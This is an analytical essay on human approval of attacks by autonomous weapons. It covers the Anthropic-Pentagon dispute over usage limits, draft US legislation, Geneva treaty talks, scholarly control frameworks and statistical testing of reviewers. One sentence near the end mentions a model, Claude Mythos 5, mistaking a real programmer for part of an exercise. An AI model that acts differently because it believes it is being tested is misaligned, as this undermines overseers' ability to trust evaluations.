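The revision followed a dispute over whether an AI company can limit how its models are used. On 9 January 2026 defence secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance within the United States. The Pentagon responded in February and March with what *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company.

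Since American policy permits autonomous weapons, "any lawful use" would include them. A supplier that relied on the directive for protection would depend on a document that its customer, the Pentagon, can rewrite. Just Security observes that nobody can agree on what an autonomous weapon is as the Pentagon pushes to put AI into weapons. A company that bans its model from "fully autonomous weapons" still has to decide whether the ban covers a drone with a supervising pilot, or software that suggests 1,000 targets in a day for people to approve.

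The Pentagon also has a serious argument. Voters can remove a government but not a company's board, and troops could die if a supplier disabled a system during a battle. Ukrainian crews had a similar problem in November, when restrictions on Starshield disrupted their missions. In June, Trump's memorandum had already directed agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on. It also directs them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, with exceptions of up to a year.

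The government's case is strongest against a supplier that keeps a hidden switch, and much weaker against one that states its limits before signing, because the Pentagon can then buy from someone else. Neither Anthropic's position nor the Pentagon's would settle whether a commander must confirm an attack. Anthropic's safeguard would bar its model from a certain kind of weapon, while the Pentagon's rule would allow that use, subject to the directive's requirements.

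### The Senate's defence bill

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence bill for fiscal 2027 on 10 June. It would put the directive's review process and the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, so that no secretary of defence could drop them alone. It also goes some way towards explaining the phrase. According to Liang, autonomous weapons would have to

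- allow people to supervise them and give those people adequate data,
- include a way to intervene or end an attack, and a fail-safe that enables manual control,
- keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target.

These requirements call for a human on the loop, who can stop an attack but need not approve it. It is unclear how they would apply to a drone whose link the enemy has jammed, because nobody can supervise it or take manual control. Read strictly, the wording could outlaw such drones. If a weapon only has to allow supervision while its link works, the wording would change very little. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, which suggests it did not intend the strict reading.

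The bill would set up a record of failures and near misses, which could be useful because people can learn about false alarms only if someone writes them down. However, the Pentagon's budget request proposes a two-thirds cut to the office that would check the tests.

The bill is much firmer about nuclear weapons. It would ban using autonomy or AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", with no reference to what is appropriate. But it leaves out a ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. Like the pledge that Biden and Xi made in 2024, the launch ban also doesn't cover the systems that warn leaders of an attack.

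Outside the nuclear field, the draft bill would forbid the military to use AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgement, according to NOTUS. This could cover planning software such as Maven, which the directive probably doesn't. But the bill does not specify what planners would have to do, so spending twenty seconds on each name might be enough to comply.

The House committee's version is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon. *U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry* (Price, 2026) reported that Congress was still considering safeguards in late October, so none of this wording was yet law.

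### A command for autonomous warfare

Hegseth wants many more of these weapons. On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a memo of 30 November sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating and 7 January for sending Trump a nominee to lead it.

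A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress, but according to the memo, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not pass legislation. The Senate committee had already recommended a similar command, so the disagreement may be more about the command's powers than about whether it should exist.

The command's approved mission is to build affordable unmanned weapons quickly and win "the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more than the United States does. The mission statement Vincent quotes doesn't mention human judgement, though one wouldn't expect a mission statement to include rules on using force. A bigger worry is that if the command produces dozens of new autonomous weapons a year, each with frequent software changes, the same few officials will have far more to review, and waivers for "urgent military need" will become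 more tempting.

### The draft text in Geneva

The United Nations talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. A group of governmental experts has met since 2017 and has been working on what diplomats call a rolling text. The 2025 versions call for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The United States prefers the word "judgement". Adding "control" makes the requirement harder to satisfy by making a decision in advance and then losing contact, but "context-appropriate" restores much of the flexibility of the Pentagon's "appropriate".

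The clearest statement on limits is the group's 2023 report, which says that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target a weapon can engage and the duration, geographical area and scale of its operation. The directive also covers time and area, but it ties them to what the commander intended, while the group asks governments to limit what a commander may intend.

Limits on time and area could reduce the risk that civilians arrive after launch, which grows the longer a drone searches for a target. However, the report gives no maximum for either and leaves each state to decide when a limit is necessary. It would be difficult to set one maximum for both a minefield-like system on an empty seabed and a drone over a suburb, but without numbers a state could call almost any limit sufficient.

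### The decision of 21 November 2026

The convention's 128 member states ended their review conference on 21 November by giving the experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument. The states will decide only after the drafting is complete whether it will be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. Decisions require consensus, so a single government can block a treaty.

- **The United States** preferred voluntary norms, Jurist reports. It has long argued that automated targeting can make strikes more accurate and spare civilians, and it does not support a ban. In 2023 it launched a non-binding declaration on military AI, which 58 states had endorsed a year later.
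- **Russia** raised procedural objections and held that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. It wants the talks to balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.
- **China** has supported a ban in principle since 2018, but on a very narrow definition. The weapons it would call unacceptable are lethal, act without human control for the whole task, cannot be stopped, strike indiscriminately and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. An army could escape that definition by fitting an off switch.
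- **The states seeking a treaty** included Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, which led the push for a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating one or were open to it.
- **The International Committee of the Red Cross** regretted that the conference had failed to agree on treaty negotiations. It wants binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control", a standard that people have debated since 2013.

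Russia's argument is partly right, because the duties to spare civilians and take precautions apply whatever weapon an army uses. But those duties fall on people, and they do not specify how much a person must know or decide when a machine picks the target. Most governments at the conference thought existing law was not made for machines that pick targets.

Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward". That is partly justified, because the experts now have a mandate to produce an instrument by a fixed date. But the United States and Russia can object again in 2028, and until then both can field weapons that the text might have restricted. The states that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as governments did with landmines in 1997. They would probably get stronger rules, but the countries building most of these weapons probably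 wouldn't sign.

### Who has to be asked?

The American directive and the Geneva text overlap a good deal, but neither establishes a general duty to ask a superior before an attack.

| | Before the military fields the weapon | Before an attack | During an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Three senior officials, unless the weapon is exempt or has a waiver | Nobody in particular | The operator, if the weapon can't stay within its limits and doesn't simply stop |
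| Senate committee's draft | The same officials, by law | Nobody in particular, except that AI may not decide to launch nuclear weapons | Nobody, but a person must be able to supervise and intervene |
| Geneva working text | Nobody by rank or office | Nobody by rank or office | Nobody by rank or office |

The Geneva text requires human judgement and control but lets each state decide who exercises them. The states' guiding principles of 2019 add that armies should operate these weapons within "a responsible chain of human command and control". A chain of command makes it possible to ask a superior for confirmation and identifies who is responsible afterwards, but it doesn't oblige anyone to ask.

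There are practical reasons for this. Armies organise their commands differently, so a treaty that named a rank would suit few of them. A Phalanx crew could not get an admiral's approval before firing at each missile. But the drafters could require every state to specify, before a mission, which kinds of attack need higher approval and who gives it, and leave the details to the state.

Armies already require a superior's confirmation for some strikes through their rules of engagement. The directive requires people who authorise or operate autonomous weapons to follow those rules, so an American drone crew may well need a general's permission for a strike near a border or an embassy. After the Patriot shootdowns in 2003, the Air Force used its own authority to require permission for every shot. Such orders can be far more specific than the directive, and a commander can issue or withdraw them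 in an afternoon. The directive would not prevent a withdrawal, and the public often would not know about it.

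## What a human-approval requirement would have to guarantee

Neither the Pentagon's directive nor the draft text in Geneva specifies what a person must know, or have time to do, for their approval of an attack to mean much. Campaigners have called since 2013 for "meaningful human control" over attacks, and scholars and the Red Cross have tried to work out what the phrase requires. They disagree mostly about how much a person must decide at the moment of attack and how much someone can decide in advance.

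### Five levels of control

In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, the roboticist Noel Sharkey (2018) ranks weapons on five levels by how people and software share the choice of a target. In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini use his levels with small changes but judge them differently.

| Level | Sharkey | Amoroso and Tamburrini |
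|---|---|---|
| 1. A person selects the target and starts the attack | Ideal | Normal rule |
| 2. Software suggests several targets and a person chooses | Acceptable with time to deliberate | Normal rule |
| 3. Software selects a target and a person must approve | Unacceptable | Exception for planned targets and places without civilians |
| 4. Software attacks unless a person stops it | Unacceptable | Exception for defending occupied sites and vehicles |
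| 5. Software attacks with no further human involvement | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |

"Human in the loop" often means level 3 and "human on the loop" means level 4, so Sharkey rejects two arrangements that armies commonly offer as safeguards.

Sharkey's reasons are psychological. People think quickly and automatically by default, and deliberate only when they have time and attention to spare. Automatic thinking fills gaps with a plausible story. An operator who sees a man firing a rifle may take him for an enemy, when a quick look around would show that he is shooting at a wolf hunting his goats. A computer's suggestion makes the story more convincing. Sharkey cites an experiment on supervising Tomahawk cruise missiles, in which operators who only approved the computer's recommendations became significantly less accurate when those recommendations were wrong. At level 4 the operator also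 has to hurry, and the attack goes ahead if he does nothing. Sharkey thinks this undermines the legal presumptions that protect civilians.

This is a good argument against quick approval, but the levels describe who proposes a target, not how well anyone checks it. Ramos's Rangers in Khowst were at level 1, since no software proposed the target, and they still fired at the wrong place. Sharkey could answer that they lacked "full contextual and situational awareness", which is one of his conditions. But soldiers rarely have that, so applying the condition strictly would forbid many ordinary rifle attacks. An officer at level 3 with an hour to check a target and a recent satellite image may be a better safeguard than one at level 1 with neither.

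Amoroso and Tamburrini want governments to agree on each exception as an "if-then" rule. The "if" part covers what the weapon is attacking, where, and how it works. Weapons that loiter, fly in swarms or learn their behaviour would need more human control because they are harder to predict. Under every exception, human control must still prevent malfunctions from harming civilians, ensure that someone is accountable, and leave the decision to kill to a person.

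This is more practical than a single rule for a Phalanx gun and a drone over a suburb. But the exception for planned targets relies too heavily on the original choice of target. Amoroso and Tamburrini reason that people have already chosen such a target, so the operator only has to confirm that nothing has changed. In May 1999 an American aircraft that was supposed to hit a Yugoslav supply warehouse bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists. The robotics professor Missy Cummings, in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), blames faulty maps and a review that missed the mistake. A pilot could truthfully have confirmed that nothing had changed since the planning. The same is true of the school in Minab, which had been a school for years. Somebody needs to recheck the original choice of a planned target.

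### Limits on the weapon and its surroundings

The user of an autonomous weapon doesn't choose exactly what it will hit, or when or where. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint study by SIPRI and the Red Cross, recommend compensating for this with a combination of three kinds of control:

- on the weapon, such as limits on its targets, running time and area, and a fail-safe,
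- on the environment, such as keeping civilians out of the area,
- on the interaction between person and machine, so that a user can supervise the weapon and step in.

A Phalanx gun at sea has some of each. A drone without a radio link can't have a supervisor, so its users have to rely on the first two. The drone that exploded in Zaporizhzhia had no supervisor and flew into a city, where its users had no control over who was nearby.

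Limits on the weapon and its surroundings have the great advantage that jamming doesn't remove them. But like any approval given in advance, they cover only the dangers somebody foresaw.

### Right for the wrong reason

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that having a person in the loop isn't enough for meaningful control, because that person may have too little information or understanding to do more than press a button. They propose two conditions instead.

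The first condition, "tracking", requires the whole system of people and machines to respond to the facts and to the human reasons that matter. For example, if there were children at the target, the system would have to detect them and change its behaviour, and if there were none, it would have to avoid reporting any.

A system can give good answers and still fail this condition. Researchers trained software that seemed very good at telling photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. But it relied on the snow behind most of the wolves, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Lavender's reported mistakes look similar, since police and civil defence workers in Gaza had communication patterns like those of militants. The process behind the Minab strike failed more plainly, because it gave the same answer after the site had changed from a naval facility to a school.

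The second condition, "tracing", requires that the outcome lead back to at least one person who properly understood the system and their own responsibility for its effects. A drunk driver is responsible for a crash, even if he could no longer drive safely, because he chose to drink. If someone else had tampered with his brakes, that person would be responsible. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado were more like a driver whose brakes had been tampered with, because others had written the overly broad description of a missile and trained the crew to trust it.

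A system can meet these conditions for human control even if people use that control badly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system under meaningful human control can serve a bad goal. They also leave open whose reasons the system should respond to, so an army could satisfy the conditions with a weapon that responds to its designers' reasons and ignores its operator's. A confirmation rule would have to name the person whose answer counts.

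### Cummings's alternative: certify the weapon

Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot who ran the Tomahawk experiment that Sharkey cites, draws a different conclusion from such failures. If people supervise badly under pressure, she would rather certify targets and weapons beforehand than rely on a person at the last moment.

Her article in Technology and Society describes how American F-15 pilots over northern Iraq in 1994 mistook two American Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard. One controller on a radar plane had given the helicopters permission to enter the area, but another controller on the same plane, who was talking to the fighters, didn't know. One government investigation counted 130 human errors.

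She proposes two layers of certification. A senior decision-maker certifies that a target is legitimate and under what conditions. The weapon's makers and the military must then prove that it can identify and attack such a target better than people would in similar circumstances. She considered Tomahawks good enough for fixed, well-mapped targets. In 2019 she thought weapons using machine learning to find moving targets fell far short. Computer vision has improved greatly since then, but a manufacturer would still have to prove that a particular weapon meets her standard. She would also end American weapons manufacturers' protection from liability for battlefield accidents.

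Her standard makes good sense for recognising objects, where testers can compare people and machines directly. It is less useful for choosing targets, and the embassy bombing is her own example of a failure to choose correctly. She says the line of accountability in such cases is clear, but that doesn't help the people in the building. Certification also can't cover faults that arise later, like the misaligned launcher near Tehran. It should therefore add to human approval when there is time for both, and replace it only when there isn't.

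### A ban on machines that target people

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) thinks neither certification nor supervision is enough for some weapons. In *Machines should not make life and death decisions*, published on its Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog on 3 December 2026, it calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that select and attack people. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (ICRC, 2025) sets out the legal case.

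The case rests on how quickly a person's legal status can change. A soldier becomes protected when he surrenders or when a wound leaves him defenceless, which may take seconds. But the user of an autonomous weapon has to judge every possible strike when switching it on, before anyone knows whom it will find. The weapon can't reliably make that judgement later, because a soldier laying down a rifle can look much the same to a sensor as one about to raise it. Even a white flag is ambiguous, since Canada and the United States treat it as a wish to negotiate, while Belgium and France treat it as surrender.

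The precedent is landmines, which governments restricted in 1980 and 1996 before most decided that this wasn't enough and banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. The 1997 treaty did not cover anti-vehicle mines. Similarly, the ICRC would still allow autonomous weapons to attack objects that are military by nature, such as missiles and warships, but only where there are no civilians and within strict limits on time, area and number of attacks.

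The argument is strong for a drone that hunts individual soldiers, as the ones near Bakhmut reportedly did. It is harder to apply to vehicles, because a tank would presumably count as an object even though its crew can also be wounded or trying to surrender. Amoroso and Tamburrini avoid this problem by requiring approval for attacks on vehicles with people in them, even in a desert.

A ban also wouldn't cover many of the earlier cases. The ICRC's definition excludes weapons that only lock on to a target someone has chosen (as with Ukraine's terminal guidance) and software that advises people (as with Maven). Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019), a briefing by the campaign group that popularised the phrase "meaningful human control", supports a ban but stresses that it wouldn't be enough. Where people are supposed to approve attacks, a rule still has to ensure that their approval is meaningful.

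### Nine guarantees

The earlier cases suggest nine things that such a rule would have to guarantee.

1. **A trigger that doesn't rely only on the machine's confidence.** Patriot's computer classified the Tornado as a missile without any sign of doubt. Some kinds of attack should therefore go to a superior whatever the machine's score, such as those near a border or those based on old records. Any person's doubt should be enough too.
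2. **Enough time.** The officer who described Lavender spent about 20 seconds on each name.
3. **Information independent of the machine.** At Minab, a recent satellite picture would have helped more than another hour with the database. The Cove's proposed script for Australian legal officers starts with a question about this, asking whether the target is lawful on evidence "independent of the AI".
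4. **A person with authority and training.** Guthrie could support Jackson at Pristina because he could speak for the British armed forces. The person also has to know how the system goes wrong, which the Patriot crews had barely learned.
5. **A working channel.** The Iranian operator who shot down Flight PS752 reportedly called his command centre, but the message never arrived. Armies should test the channel under jamming and heavy traffic, and check that the person at the other end receives the information that others in the same headquarters have.
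6. **A safe default.** That operator fired when no answer came. If the popular account of the submarine B-59 is right, a single refusal was enough to keep its nuclear torpedo in the tube.
7. **Freedom to refuse without penalty.** Petrov received a reprimand after he correctly judged a nuclear alarm to be false. The Cove tells commanders, "You can say no," but few will if they expect a refusal to damage their careers.
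8. **A limit on workload.** Maven helped produce more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war. The limit should apply to each reviewer, so that a longer target list requires more reviewers.
9. **A record that fixes responsibility.** The tapes from the Vincennes showed that the airliner was climbing, after the crew and the country's most senior officer had said the opposite. A record should show who approved the attack, what they saw, how long they had and which warnings they dismissed.

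A procedure can include several of these guarantees and still lack the most important one, a way to stop a strike. The Cove suggests flagging a recommended target when the AI's training data is suspect, for example because its source is unknown. The flag would change the paperwork and the later review, but it wouldn't stop the strike. In the Minab case, according to CNN, staff already had warnings they could ignore.

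### Weapons that fire unless someone stops them

Evidence, authority, training and workload matter in much the same way whether a person must approve an attack or only has the power to stop it. The other guarantees need a different design for each arrangement.

| Guarantee | Human in the loop | Human on the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Every attack prompts a request, so the system must mark the ones that need a harder look | An alarm must tell the supervisor which attack to stop |
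| Time | Too little time delays the attack | Too little time lets the attack happen |
| Channel | A broken link prevents approval | A broken link should itself stop the weapon |
| Default | Silence means hold fire | Silence means fire, so safety depends on limits set beforehand |
| Freedom to refuse | The person can withhold approval | The person must act quickly, perhaps against a whole crew's expectations |
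| Record | Each approval leaves a trace | Doing nothing leaves no trace, so the system must log what the supervisor could see |

The most important difference between a human in the loop and a human on the loop is what happens when that person does nothing. Someone who is busy, confused or asleep makes an army less effective if its weapons need approval to fire, but more dangerous if they fire unless someone stops them. The ICRC would require weapons that a user can't supervise to have a mechanism that destroys or neutralises them, plus a backup that deactivates them. This limits how long a mistake can last, but it may come too late to prevent the first one.

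### Why one weak step matters

Suppose that each of the five steps of confirmation, from noticing a reason to stop to acting on the answer, works 90% of the time and that failures are independent. All five then work together

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 59% of the time.

For the whole process to work 90% of the time, each step would have to work about 97.9% of the time. Making only one step perfect would raise the overall success rate to just 66%.

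The steps may not fail independently, because an exhausted crew might fail at several at once. If each of the five steps works 90% of the time, the chance that all five work is 90% if they always fail on the same occasions and 50% if no two ever fail together. On the Vincennes, the steps that worked could not make up for the lack of an informed answer.

Changing the design can affect the result more than putting extra effort into one step. The table below uses the same invented 90% in every row but the last.

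| Arrangement | Wrongful attacks stopped |
|---|---|
| Crew must notice and ask; no answer means fire | 59% |
| Crew must notice and ask; no answer means hold fire | 67% |
| Weapon always asks; no answer means hold fire | 83% |
| Weapon always asks; no answer means hold fire; only 20% of answers are informed | 26% |

In the third row, the request fails to get through 10% of the time, and the weapon then holds fire. The rest of the time, the superior must give an informed answer and the crew must follow it, so the share of wrongful attacks stopped is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 83%. The rubber-stamp approval in the last row stops far fewer wrongful attacks than a crew that has to think of asking, and more than a third of the attacks it does stop are stopped only because the link was down. An army that adds an approval button and then overloads the people who press it could be worse off than before.

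### Testing reviewers with false targets

An army can test whether its reviewers give informed answers by planting false targets among the real ones. Airports test baggage screeners similarly by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans. One planted file might describe a school as a barracks, and another might label an airliner's track as a fighter. A separate team would keep the list of false files hidden from reviewers, and a lock that reviewers can't open would prevent planted targets from reaching any weapon.

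This directly applies Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's idea of tracking, because it checks whether changing the facts changes the decision.

A team that catches 59 false targets in a row has shown, with 95% confidence, that it catches at least 95% of them. If a team catches a fraction *c* of false targets, the chance that it catches *n* in a row is *cⁿ*. For a team that catches 95%, the chance of catching 59 in a row is 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 4.8%, and it is lower for any worse team. Showing a catch rate of at least 99% at the same confidence level takes 299 trials without a miss.

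This is a demanding test, even for good reviewers.

| True share of false targets caught | Chance of passing 59 trials without a miss |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.0002% |
| 95% | 5% |
| 99% | 55% |
| 99.9% | 94% |

The army could instead run 93 trials and allow one miss, which gives the same assurance at the 95% standard. It also has to record how often reviewers refuse genuine targets, because a team that rejected every target would pass without a miss.

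Even the standard may be too low. If 10 of every 1,000 targets are wrong, a team that catches 95% of the errors still lets through one wrong target for every 2,000 it reviews. At the pace of the first day in Iran, that would be one wrong target every two days.

The test requires many files. If one file in 100 is planted, 59 trials take 5,900 files and 299 trials take 29,900, more than twice the number of targets that American and Israeli forces struck in the first month of the war. Planting more would be quicker, but reviewers look harder when they meet mistakes often, so the result would overstate how well they normally catch them. The trials also have to vary, because a team that catches 59 mislabelled schools might still miss a mislabelled ship.

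Testers can plant only the mistakes they can imagine. They could easily test whether an approver notices a playground, but it would be much harder to invent a case like Pristina, where the danger lay in what two governments had just agreed. Officers could write such scenarios, but there might be too few to give a meaningful percentage of mistakes caught.

Finally, a reviewer might dismiss a real oddity as part of the test, much as Claude Mythos 5 took a real programmer for part of an exercise. Reviewers should therefore always respond to anything suspicious by holding the target, and should learn only afterwards whether the oddity was planted. Despite these limits, such a test would show far more than a commander's assurance that a human made the final decision.

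### What approval costs

Twenty reviewers working separately could spend about 14 minutes on each of 1,000 targets in a 12-hour day. Their pay would be modest compared with the cost of the weapons, since Cummings put the price of a single Tomahawk at about a million dollars in 2019. Far fewer people have the authority to approve a politically dangerous strike, which is a reason to send them only the difficult cases.

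Delay is the more serious problem when a target can move or shoot. An army could estimate the harm by counting the genuine targets that escape during review and recording what they do next. It could then allow faster approval for the kinds of target where waiting gets people killed, and keep the slower procedure for buildings that can be struck later.

### When nobody can approve each attack

No superior can approve each shot at a salvo of missiles. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept supervision with a veto in that case, and concede that some defensive actions may be too fast for a person even to follow. They suggest that a display could use colours to show how closely each incoming object resembles a known projectile. The colours might help a supervisor choose where to look, although they again depend on the machine's estimate.

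The nine guarantees can instead apply to the decision to switch the weapon to automatic fire. The permission should name the area and the kinds of target, and expire after a set time, or sooner if conditions change, for example if an airport reopens. Cummings's certification is most useful here, because the machine has to recognise a missile without a person checking.

Commanders shouldn't be able to create an exception to the approval requirement merely by choosing a fast weapon. The ICRC argues that using an autonomous weapon can't by itself justify skipping a feasible precaution, and that the law may require a slower weapon if that would allow someone to intervene and spare civilians.
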